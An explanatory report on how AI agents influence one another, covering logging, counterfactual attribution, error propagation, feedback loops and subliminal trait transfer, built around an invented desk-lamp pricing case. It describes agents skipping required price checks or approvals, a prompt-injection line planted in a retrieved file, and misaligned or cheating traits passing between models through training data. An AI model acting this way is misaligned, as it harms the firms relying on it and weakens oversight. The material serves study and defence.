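# Tracing how AI systems influence one another: channels, feedback loops, failure attribution and logging

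## What does it mean for one AI system to shape what another does?

One AI system influences another when its output changes what the other does. A model may summarise a document for a second model that acts on the summary, or a program may publish a price that another firm's program responds to. Companies build some of these chains on purpose, but others form unplanned because AI systems read files, databases and web pages that other AI systems write. When something goes wrong at the end of a chain, the cause may be several systems back, sometimes inside another company. Tracing influence means using records or experiments to work out which system's output made a difference.

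Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can act over many steps. The model on its own only takes in text and produces text. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a database query, or a function that sends an email or changes a price. On each turn of the loop, the model reads its input, writes a tool call and receives the result as more text. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also counts memory among an agent's basic parts. The agent stores each new experience and retrieves old ones, so a file it read on Monday can change what it does on Thursday.

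An orchestrator is a program or model that assigns work to others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one, a lead agent that plans a research task and starts subagents to search in parallel. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". This was so vague that one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

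"System" here means any model, agent, tool or service that has its own operator or its own logs. A log is a time-stamped record that software keeps of its own operations. A channel is any route by which one system's output can reach another system's input, whether or not anyone intended it. Many channels consist of shared state, which means the files, caches, databases, memories and web pages that several systems can read or write.

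### A misplaced decimal

In an invented case, a supplier sells desk lamps to a retailer. Every morning the supplier's stock agent writes a summary file of quantities and unit costs to a folder that the retailer can read. One Tuesday at 09:00 the agent writes the cost of a lamp as $4.00 instead of $40.00. At 09:20 the retailer's pricing agent reads the file. Its instructions require it to compare any new price with last week's before publishing, but it skips that check, adds the usual 50 percent markup and publishes a price of $6.00 instead of $60.00. At 09:45 a third firm's purchasing agent, which scans shop prices for bargains, orders 500 lamps for $3,000 instead of $30,000.

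The case has three agents with three owners, and no owner can see the other two's logs. Somebody at the retailer now has to explain the loss, and will probably slide through four claims without noticing the joins:

1. The stock agent acted before the pricing agent.
2. Information from the stock agent reached the pricing agent.
3. The pricing agent would have acted differently without the stock agent's file.
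4. The supplier, which operates the stock agent, is responsible.

### What each claim needs

Establishing which event came first requires timestamps from clocks that agree. When events are twenty minutes apart, small differences between clocks don't matter. But automated services often respond within milliseconds, and two firms' clocks can easily differ by more than that.

Even with perfect clocks, we would not know whether the pricing agent ever opened Tuesday's file. It might have worked from Monday's cached copy. Or a manufacturer's price feed might have carried the same wrong decimal to both firms, so the two errors match because they share a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the mistake this second case invites, which is to reason that without the supplier's error there would have been no faulty feed, and that without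 the faulty feed there would have been no wrong price. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory the entry sets out, ruled out reasoning backward from effect to cause in this way. His theory holds the past fixed and changes only the event in question. If the supplier's file had been correct and the manufacturer's feed still wrong, the lamp would still have gone on sale at $6.00.

To show that information arrived, the retailer needs a record of which version of the file the pricing agent read and, ideally, the exact text that entered the model's input. The supplier's record of sending the file is weaker evidence, since the retailer's software may have cut the file short or dropped it. Trace context, the identifiers that systems pass along with a request, can link the two firms' records if both firms support it.

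A message can reach an AI system without influencing what it does. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three ways communication can fail: the message loses essential information, the sender never passes on the relevant evidence, or the recipient has the evidence but doesn't use it correctly. A full record of the delivered text can reveal the first two failures, but it can't establish whether the recipient used the evidence correctly.

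Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, had agents learn simple two-player games with a message channel. They distinguished "positive signaling", where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from "positive listening", where a message changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. In one scenario the messages carried information about the sender's next move but had no effect on the other player, although anyone reading the transcript would have concluded that the two were coordinating.

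Results averaged over a whole test can mislead in the opposite direction. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass each other internal numerical representations instead of text, and swapped the message just before it entered the receiver. On a set of school maths problems, adding the message changed the accuracy of a small model by −1.00 percentage points, which looks like a channel that does nothing. In fact a message about some other problem cost the receiver 6.17 points, and having the content match the problem at hand won back 5.17. Two influences had nearly cancelled. (With a larger model both signs flipped, so nobody should generalise from the direction.)

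The claim that the pricing agent would have acted differently is about a case that did not happen on Tuesday, so to test it the retailer has to give the same agent a correct file and see what price it sets. If the price is still $6.00, perhaps because the retailer's own template drops a digit, then the supplier's error reached the agent but did not change the price.

If the answer is $60.00, whether the supplier owes the retailer $27,000 still depends on who had which duty, what each party could foresee, and what the contract and the law require. The retailer's agent skipped a check meant to catch exactly this kind of mistake, and the third firm might have recognised an obvious error and bought anyway. Very little of the evidence needed to assign responsibility is in anybody's logs.

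*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a medical example to show how a proven effect can even mislead about who was at fault. An AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The AI suggests treatment C, and the patient does badly. Analysis then shows that suggesting treatment E would probably have led to a better outcome. But E may be no better as a treatment, and suggesting it might have helped only by prompting the clinician to step in. The paper therefore defines a separate quantity for the part of an effect that passes through other agents' responses, and *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides that part among the individual agents. In the lamp case, much of the supplier's effect on the loss runs through a check that the retailer's agent did not make, and measuring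 that share does not establish how much blame either one deserves.

### Influence as a difference in probability

Under a counterfactual definition, system A influences system B if B would have behaved differently had A acted otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume expressing this idea in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a training signal. They substituted alternative actions for the one an agent had taken, computed how much this shifted another agent's probabilities for its next action, and rewarded the first agent for the shift. In a game about gathering apples, one agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple. Its movement revealed apples outside a neighbour's view,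 so it influenced the neighbour without sending a message.

The simple definition fails in cases that philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose the retailer keeps a backup file with the same wrong decimal, and the pricing agent opens it only when the supplier's file is missing. Without the supplier's file the price would still have been $6.00, so the test wrongly implies that the supplier's file didn't cause the error. Lewis's solution was to check each step between cause and effect. The price depended on the text in the model's input, and that text depended on the supplier's file. An investigator who compares only the first step and the last will miss such cases.

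Chance matters more in practice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. So we may only be able to say that the pricing agent would usually have published $60.00 if the file had been correct. Lewis met the same difficulty with the example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Someone turns a dial that makes an explosion more likely, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was a cause, although the bomb might have gone off anyway. Under his revised definition, an event counts as a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it.

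In symbols, the influence of an action *a*, compared with an alternative *a′*, is

P(outcome | do(*a*)) − P(outcome | do(*a′*)).

P stands for probability, and "do" means that someone sets the action instead of waiting for cases where it happens by itself. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, although cleaning them does not lower the risk. Likewise, the retailer's prices will be low on many days when the supplier's file shows low costs, partly because real clearance sales move both numbers. Writing $4.00 into the file on an ordinary day would separate the file's effect from the sale's, which watching the two firms for a year would not do.

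Suppose the retailer runs its agent 100 times on the faulty file and 100 times on a correct one. The price comes out below $10 in 62 runs with the faulty file (in the other 38, the agent makes the check and catches the error) and in 2 runs with the correct file. The influence is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. That is the average effect of such a file on such an agent, but the retailer wants to know whether the file caused Tuesday's low price. If only 2 runs in 100 fail with a correct file, then at most 2 of the 62 failures would have happened anyway, and at least 60 of them, or about 97 percent, would not have happened without the faulty file. Both figures are correct, but people who confuse them will disagree needlessly.

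*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measured a difference of this kind. Three agents prepared a message for a fourth, the executor, which then chose one action. Zhu generated each message once, kept it fixed, and gave the same executor the real message, a neutral placebo in the same format, or no message. On tasks where the executor already had a safe option, it broke policy in 21.4 percent of cases with the real message, 5.0 percent with the placebo and 1.0 percent with no message. The violations included acting without a required approval or other prerequisite, which is close to the skipped price check.

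A figure for influence means little unless the report states what it is compared with. Here, the influence was 16.4 points compared with the placebo and 20.3 points compared with no message. The executor that received no message looks safest partly because it got less done. It completed 55.9 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks, compared with 96.5 percent with the message.

The content of a message mattered far more than its presence. In a follow-up, when the message recommended acting directly, 218 of 219 executors broke policy, compared with 21 of 219 when it was swapped for a neutral replacement. When the message recommended checking first, none of 713 broke policy, compared with 39 of 713 with the replacement. The tasks were synthetic and allowed only one action, so these rates do not carry over to deployed agents, but messages sent through the same channel clearly could either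 increase or reduce violations.

The follow-up also shows that rerunning only the failures can overstate a message's effect. Hiding the message removed 209 of the 218 violations but produced 31 new ones in cases that had gone well before, so the net reduction was 178 out of 959, or 18.6 percentage points. When Zhu reran 192 of the cases with identical prompts, the action changed at least once in 14 of them. Because outcomes can vary in this way, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which reruns recorded tasks with one step changed, reports a spread of outcomes for every change.

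### Why ordinary debugging falls short

A programmer who debugs conventional software reproduces the failure, steps through the code and finds the faulty line. Each of these steps is harder with agents. A conventional pricing program would read one field in the supplier's file, but the pricing agent reads the whole file as text, and a stray remark such as "clearance, must go" could matter as much as the number. The agent's decision to skip the check isn't in any line of code. The call that publishes the price is easy to find in a log, but it only carries out a decision the agent made a step earlier. Shah makes the same point about a similar case, a wrongly issued refund. Anthropic reports that small changes to a lead agent can unpredictably change how its subagents behave.

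Reproducing the failure is no easier. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, using tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement across runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments, the values the agent put into the calls. The final text matched exactly less than 5 percent of the time. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The variation in arguments was mostly harmless in those tasks, but for a pricing agent it could mean a different price on each run.

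Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero makes it always pick the most probable token. This reduces variation in its answers but doesn't eliminate it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. That order affects rounding, which occasionally changes which token is most probable. Other users' requests had therefore changed the answer without passing any information to it, so the third of the retailer's four claims can be true even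 when the second is false. Thinking Machines also built a fix that made all 1,000 answers identical, though it ran more slowly.

Only whoever runs the server can apply that fix, and the retailer probably rents its model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that commercial providers also change their systems without notice, so the model that answers on Friday may differ from the one that set Tuesday's price. The retailer can test its own agent on a corrected file, but to test the other agents it needs help from two other firms, both of which have a financial stake in the answer. It cannot rerun the stock agent on its own to learn how the decimal moved, or the purchasing agent to learn whether it would have bought 500 lamps at $60.00.

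## By what routes does influence pass between systems?

The supplier's stock file is an easy channel to investigate because both firms know it exists. Other channels are harder to find, and some never appear in the logs of the system they affect. The table lists the channels from most to least visible.

| Channel | What passes | How long the effect can lag | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
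| Messages and delegated tasks | Instructions, results, evidence | Milliseconds to minutes, or longer in a queue | The text sent and the text that entered the receiver's input |
| Tool results and retrieved documents | Data, plus any instructions in the text | Seconds after the call, though the text may be years old | The call, its arguments and a copy of what came back |
| Shared state | Files, cached answers, memories | Until someone deletes or overwrites the item | Every write and every read, with the version |
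| Changes to the outside world | Prices, stock levels, bookings | Minutes to months | One system's actions and another's observations, which somebody must match |
| Training data and rewards | Changes to the model itself | Months, then for as long as the model is in use | Which model wrote or scored each training example |

The categories overlap. A web page is shared state while it sits on a server and becomes a retrieved document when an agent fetches it. The wrong decimal began in a shared file, became a tool result when the pricing agent opened that file, and reached the third firm through a public shop page.

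### Messages and delegated tasks

When one agent hands work to another, the text goes straight into the receiver's input, and agent software usually logs it. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish messages that request action, return observations from tools, or pass evidence to another agent for checking or a decision. They dropped, delayed, duplicated or corrupted such messages in an experiment of more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 percent of those runs failed.

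A message can fail unnoticed even when it is logged. Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate failure signal. When part of a message's content was missing, the figure was 76.2 percent. A message that has lost a paragraph is still valid text, so the receiver continues.

Under these faults, a flat team of peers completed 53.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for agents working in sequence and 3.2 percent for a hierarchy. Most of the gap came from faults in passing evidence between agents, where the flat team often had a second path to the same information. In matched cases, switching to the flat arrangement turned 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failures into successes, while switching to another language model did so for at most 4.5 percent.

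### How far a planted error spreads

Other experiments leave the messages intact and plant an error in one agent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by measuring plain copying. Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, and one started with a meaningless random codeword. The codeword had reached an agent if it appeared exactly in that agent's output. Over 20 trials of each arrangement, it reached all the agents in a star (a hub that exchanges messages with every other agent), 98 percent where every agent read every other, and 92 percent in a one-way chain. The codeword made no claim that an agent could dispute, so this test shows how fast text travels but little about how readily agents accept claims.

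The second test used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues put it in one agent's standing instructions, in small teams built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even though the teams included reviewers. In the sixth, an average of 89.2 percent of agents did. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at an ordinary worker reached 9.7 percent of agents in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary mistake would produce, since developers train models to trust their standing instructions.

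Xie and colleagues also fitted a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* carries the error in round *t*. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages *i* reads, β is the chance that one such message passes the error on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. While the error is still rare, it should grow if β × ρ > δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly a signal multiplies as it circulates. For five agents who all read each other, ρ is 4, and the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the condition holds easily (1.48 against 0.025). In a one-way chain nothing circulates and ρ is 0. The condition then predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the chain. An error can travel the whole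 length of a pipeline without multiplying, so the condition is a poor guide to pipelines.

An error also does more damage when all the agents receive it at the start than when only one does. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave teams of agents questions that require combining several documents, and put errors into either one agent's input or the input that all the agents shared. They tested six arrangements with three models. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The manufacturer's faulty price feed in the lamp case would be a shared error, and agents that have the same wrong figure can't correct one another.

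Experiments have given conflicting results about which arrangement of agents is safest. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions that a team of six GPT-3.5 agents had answered correctly and forced one agent to be wrong. By their measure, this spoiled the team's answer up to 19 percent less often in a chain than in a fully connected team, though the chain was also worse at spreading a correct answer planted in one agent. But in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), the chain lost the most accuracy, with a drop of 23.72, compared with 10.54 for a flat team and 5.51 for a hierarchy.

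Much of the disagreement probably comes down to whether some later agent has independent access to the right information, since a link that only repeats the same error doesn't help. The hierarchies that did well had an evaluator that saw several agents' answers to the same subtask, and the flat team that withstood Zhou's message faults had a second route to the evidence.

Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports 500 runs in which agents refined each other's answers. In chains of three agents, a score for false content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. These were the models' own mistakes, which may be easier to catch than a planted notice. Investigators therefore can't reliably infer from the size of the final error how large the original was or how far back it occurred.

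### Tool results and retrieved text

A tool result enters the model's input much as a message does, but its author may never have heard of the agent that reads it. Qi and colleagues describe retrieval-augmented generation as one way to extend what a model knows. Software fetches relevant documents from an outside collection while the model works on an answer. A log that holds only a document's address is weak evidence of what the model read, because the page may have changed since.

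A language model can treat retrieved text as an instruction as well as a fact. It processes its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any file it opens together, as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but nothing in the model enforces that priority, and it sometimes fails. Suppose the stock file contained the line "clearance items: publish without review". The supplier may have meant it for its own staff, but the retailer's agent could take it as permission to skip the price check.

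Removing every command from retrieved text would not solve this, because users often want an agent to follow a document, such as an installation guide. A statement of fact can also redirect an agent just as well as a command. An agent that believes Xie's notice that a data source had moved will fetch its data from somewhere else. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such text on purpose, but it can also happen by accident.

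### Files, caches and memories

A system that writes to shared state doesn't specify who will read it. The supplier's agent writes its file at 09:00, and any number of systems may read it that day or next year. Similarly, a tool result stored in an agent's own memory in March can shape a decision in June, even if the agent makes no related tool call in June. The June log might contain the remembered text, but an investigator needs the record of the March write to learn where it came from. Caches make tracing harder still, because they avoid repeating the call that would have left a record.

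Correcting the source doesn't correct what others have already made from it. If the supplier fixes its file at 10:00, a summary that another agent wrote at 09:30 still contains the wrong cost. Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of work that an error had affected before someone stepped in, and found 1.0 for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. The number rises partly because more rounds have passed by step 6, but each affected round may have left a document that somebody now has to find.

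Agents can also create shared state that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they improvised a message board in the July 2026 Hugging Face case.

### Changes in the outside world

The third firm's order for 500 desk lamps uses up the retailer's stock. A fourth firm's forecasting agent, which monitors stock levels, detects a surge in demand for the lamps and advises its client to order more. The purchasing agent influenced the forecasting agent without sending it anything, by changing a stock level that any other buyer could also have changed.

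Even if both logs are complete, they may not reveal the connection, because one contains an order, the other contains a stock reading, and they share no identifier. An investigator must match them by product, quantity and time, and rule out the other buyers. The delay between the two entries depends on how often the second system checks the stock level, which could be every minute or once a quarter. Computing resources can carry influence in this way too. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the users whose requests changed each other's answers shared only a server. When such a change later affects the system that made it, the result is a feedback loop.

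### Training data and rewards

All the routes above change what a model reads, while training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns any input into an output. Developers often use distillation, training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. In reinforcement learning, a scorer, often another model, rates a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

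One system can influence another just by scoring its behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model cheat at chess by searching for a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs. The search favoured vectors that made the model win more games and cheat more seriously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how serious the cheating was, so its ratings shaped the cheating model even though it never sent that model a message.

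In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. This is harder to audit than a false statement written by the teacher, which an auditor can look for in the data.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that doesn't refer to the trait, and they published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal, such as the owl, or a favourite tree. They had it generate sequences of numbers, removed references to the trait, and trained a student model on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), when asked about its favourites, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60 percent of the time,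 compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the data were computer code.

Harmful traits passed in the same way. Cloud's team used a misaligned teacher that gave malicious answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, quoted in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at matching them to traits.

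The effect mostly disappears when teacher and student come from different base models, which is the best answer to Hickok. If the numbers contained a readable reference to owls, any capable student should be able to pick it up. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. Trained on what remained, a student from the same base model improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent accuracy. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control, although it reached 80.9 percent when they trained it on counting directly.

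Cloud's team also offered a theoretical explanation. In its simplest form, teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

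Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, and it is positive whenever the outputs differ. The argument holds for any input, including number sequences. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the overlap can have either sign.

This argument covers one small step, and it doesn't predict which traits will become noticeable. It also assumes a teacher with altered weights, whereas the owl-loving teacher had only a prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain the prompted case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. In two open models, a prompt such as "You love cats" acted much like a steering vector, and training on the resulting numbers gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, almost nothing transferred. Steering vectors are unlikely to be the whole mechanism,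 since the letter-counting student retained some accuracy on counts beyond the training range, where the best steering vector Dubiński's team could find scored zero.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reproduced the animal experiment in Gemma and Llama models with 30,000 number lists per animal. Adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made the effect 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Noise should weaken a signal based on meaning, so the result suggests that the trait passes through accidental quirks the two models share.

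More complicated behaviour can pass too. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number sequences from the model that cheats at chess, and the students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for male names. In both experiments the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens, which contain far more information than the numbers alone. When students learned from only the numbers, transferring the French behaviour took 4.5 million examples instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0 percent. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim that it matters in commercial training.

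Subliminal learning is much weaker without a shared base model, but it can still occur. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number sequences. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, which is still well above chance, but the median gain was only 0.8 points.

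A trait can also pass between models through selected data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that takes existing pairs of better and worse answers, scores each pair by how much a biasing prompt shifts a model's preference between the two, and uses the scores to choose training data. Training on the chosen pairs strengthens the trait targeted by the prompt, even in other kinds of model, although the biased model wrote none of the text.

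No runtime log could reveal this route, because the influence happens before the student starts work. A complete log of the owl-loving student would contain a question about animals and the answer "owl", with no message, tool call, file or memory from the teacher in between. The teacher's log would contain a prompt about owls and many lists of numbers. To connect the two logs, an investigator needs provenance records of which model wrote the training data and which models learned from it, and even those would establish only that influence was possible. Some methods, including one in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects*, can recover a hidden trait from the dataset itself, but they require the training data, which outsiders rarely have. To prove the influence, the developer would have to train a second student on data from a teacher without the trait and compare the two students.

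## How do systems that react to each other form feedback loops?

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to its own input through other systems. Two booksellers' pricing programs formed one on Amazon in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen found it when a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, $2,198,177.95.

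Eisen followed the prices and worked out both programs' rules. His blog post survives in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. So if bordeebook starts a round at price *p*, profnath moves to 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook then moves to

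1.270589 × 0.9983 × *p* ≈ 1.268*p*.

The loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a change, here about 1.268. Ten rounds multiply the price by 1.268 ten times over, or about 10.8. Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which allows ten daily rounds. The recorded prices fit almost to the dollar:

| Rounds after Eisen's first look | bordeebook's price, calculated | bordeebook's price, recorded |
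|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

A programmer who tested either program alone would have found it following its rule correctly, though neither had a price limit. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook charged more because it didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. The prices grew because the two factors multiply to more than 1. With profnath's factor fixed, any bordeebook markup above 0.17 percent would have had that effect.

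On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Resetting a price doesn't change the rule that produced it, and *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price had risen to $237.19 on 23 April. At the old gain, the pair would have needed 41 rounds to get from $106.23 to $1.73 million again. By 26 April profnath had dropped out, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011).

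### Gain and delay

The same arithmetic works for other loops if we measure a disturbance as the distance from where the systems would otherwise settle. With a constant gain *g*, a disturbance *d* becomes *gd* after one round and *g*ⁿ*d* after *n* rounds. It grows if *g* is above 1 and shrinks if *g* is between 0 and 1. A negative gain reverses the disturbance each round, so the systems swing back and forth, and the swings grow if *g* is below −1.

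Suppose two shops each price a desk lamp at $30 plus half of the other's price. Both settle at $60, and the loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a misplaced decimal puts the first shop's lamp at $6, which is $54 too low, the second shop drops to $33 and the first then returns to $46.50, which is $13.50 too low, a quarter of the original error. After three rounds the first shop is within a dollar of $60. An investigator who arrives the next day would find normal prices, though perhaps 500 lamps had already sold for too little.

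Delay can make a loop unstable even when every correction goes in the right direction. A person under a slow shower keeps turning the tap because the hot water hasn't arrived yet, and then gets too much of it. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed the equivalent problem for agents whose errors a checker corrects after a lag. In the simplest case,

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − α*e*(*t* − *L*),

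where *e* is the error, α is the strength of the correction and *L* is the lag in rounds. Take an error of 10 and α = 0.5. With no lag, the error goes 10, 5, 2.5 and so on towards zero. With a lag of five rounds, the checker is still subtracting 5 when the error has already gone, so the error goes 10, 5, 0, −5 and on down to −22.5 before it turns, and later swings are larger still. The limit on α falls from 2 with no lag to about 0.285 with a lag of five.

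Itkin also tried this with six language models. Groups of agents estimated eight numerical quantities while a program that had the correct answers sent them corrections with α = 0.5. With the five-round lag, 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model, swung above and below the right answer, compared with 0 to 4 percent with no lag. Itkin prompted the agents to follow the corrections, so the results show that language models can oscillate when corrections lag, but not that ordinary fact-checking would cause this. A later test on 400 factual questions, with a language model as the checker, did not establish whether the lag made errors more variable.

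Supply chains are a more familiar example of delayed feedback. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) uses the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order. Small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

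In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language-model agents ran a chain of this kind. When every firm ordered what its customer had ordered, there was almost no amplification. A standard rule, which tops up stock to a fixed target, made the variance of the retailer's orders 6 to 7 times that of customer demand. With language models, it was 7 to 25 times. One typical retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. Its stated reasons suggest that it counted goods in transit but reacted in bursts, so delay is probably only part of the explanation. The agents still met at least 94 percent of customer demand in every game, so a retailer that monitored only its service to customers might not have noticed the problems it was causing its suppliers.

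### Models that change their own training data

A feedback loop can also run through training. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on the resulting loans, the training data partly reflects the effects of the model's earlier predictions.

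Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once the bank uses that model. Each retraining finds the parameters that best fit the data produced by the previous ones. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on one model if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.)
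- γ describes how sharply the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ holds the best-fitting parameters firmly in place.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. A large β means that a small shift in the data can push the parameters a long way.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. The condition requires this ratio to be below 1.

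Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly lamp sales and advertises more when the forecast is higher. It sells 100 lamps whatever the forecast, plus half a lamp for every lamp forecast, so ε = 0.5. With the loss ½(θ − sales)², where θ is the forecast, β and γ both equal 1, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. The forecast starts at 100, rises to 150, 175 and 187.5 with each retraining, and settles at 200. If every lamp forecast added 1.2 sales instead, the forecast would go from 100 to 220, 364 and 537, and keep growing until the retailer ran out of lamps or customers.

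The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that doesn't meet it may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that never does. In their example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, so with each retraining the model's prediction switches between 1 and 0. A navigation app could produce a similar cycle if its forecast of a traffic jam sent every driver down another road.

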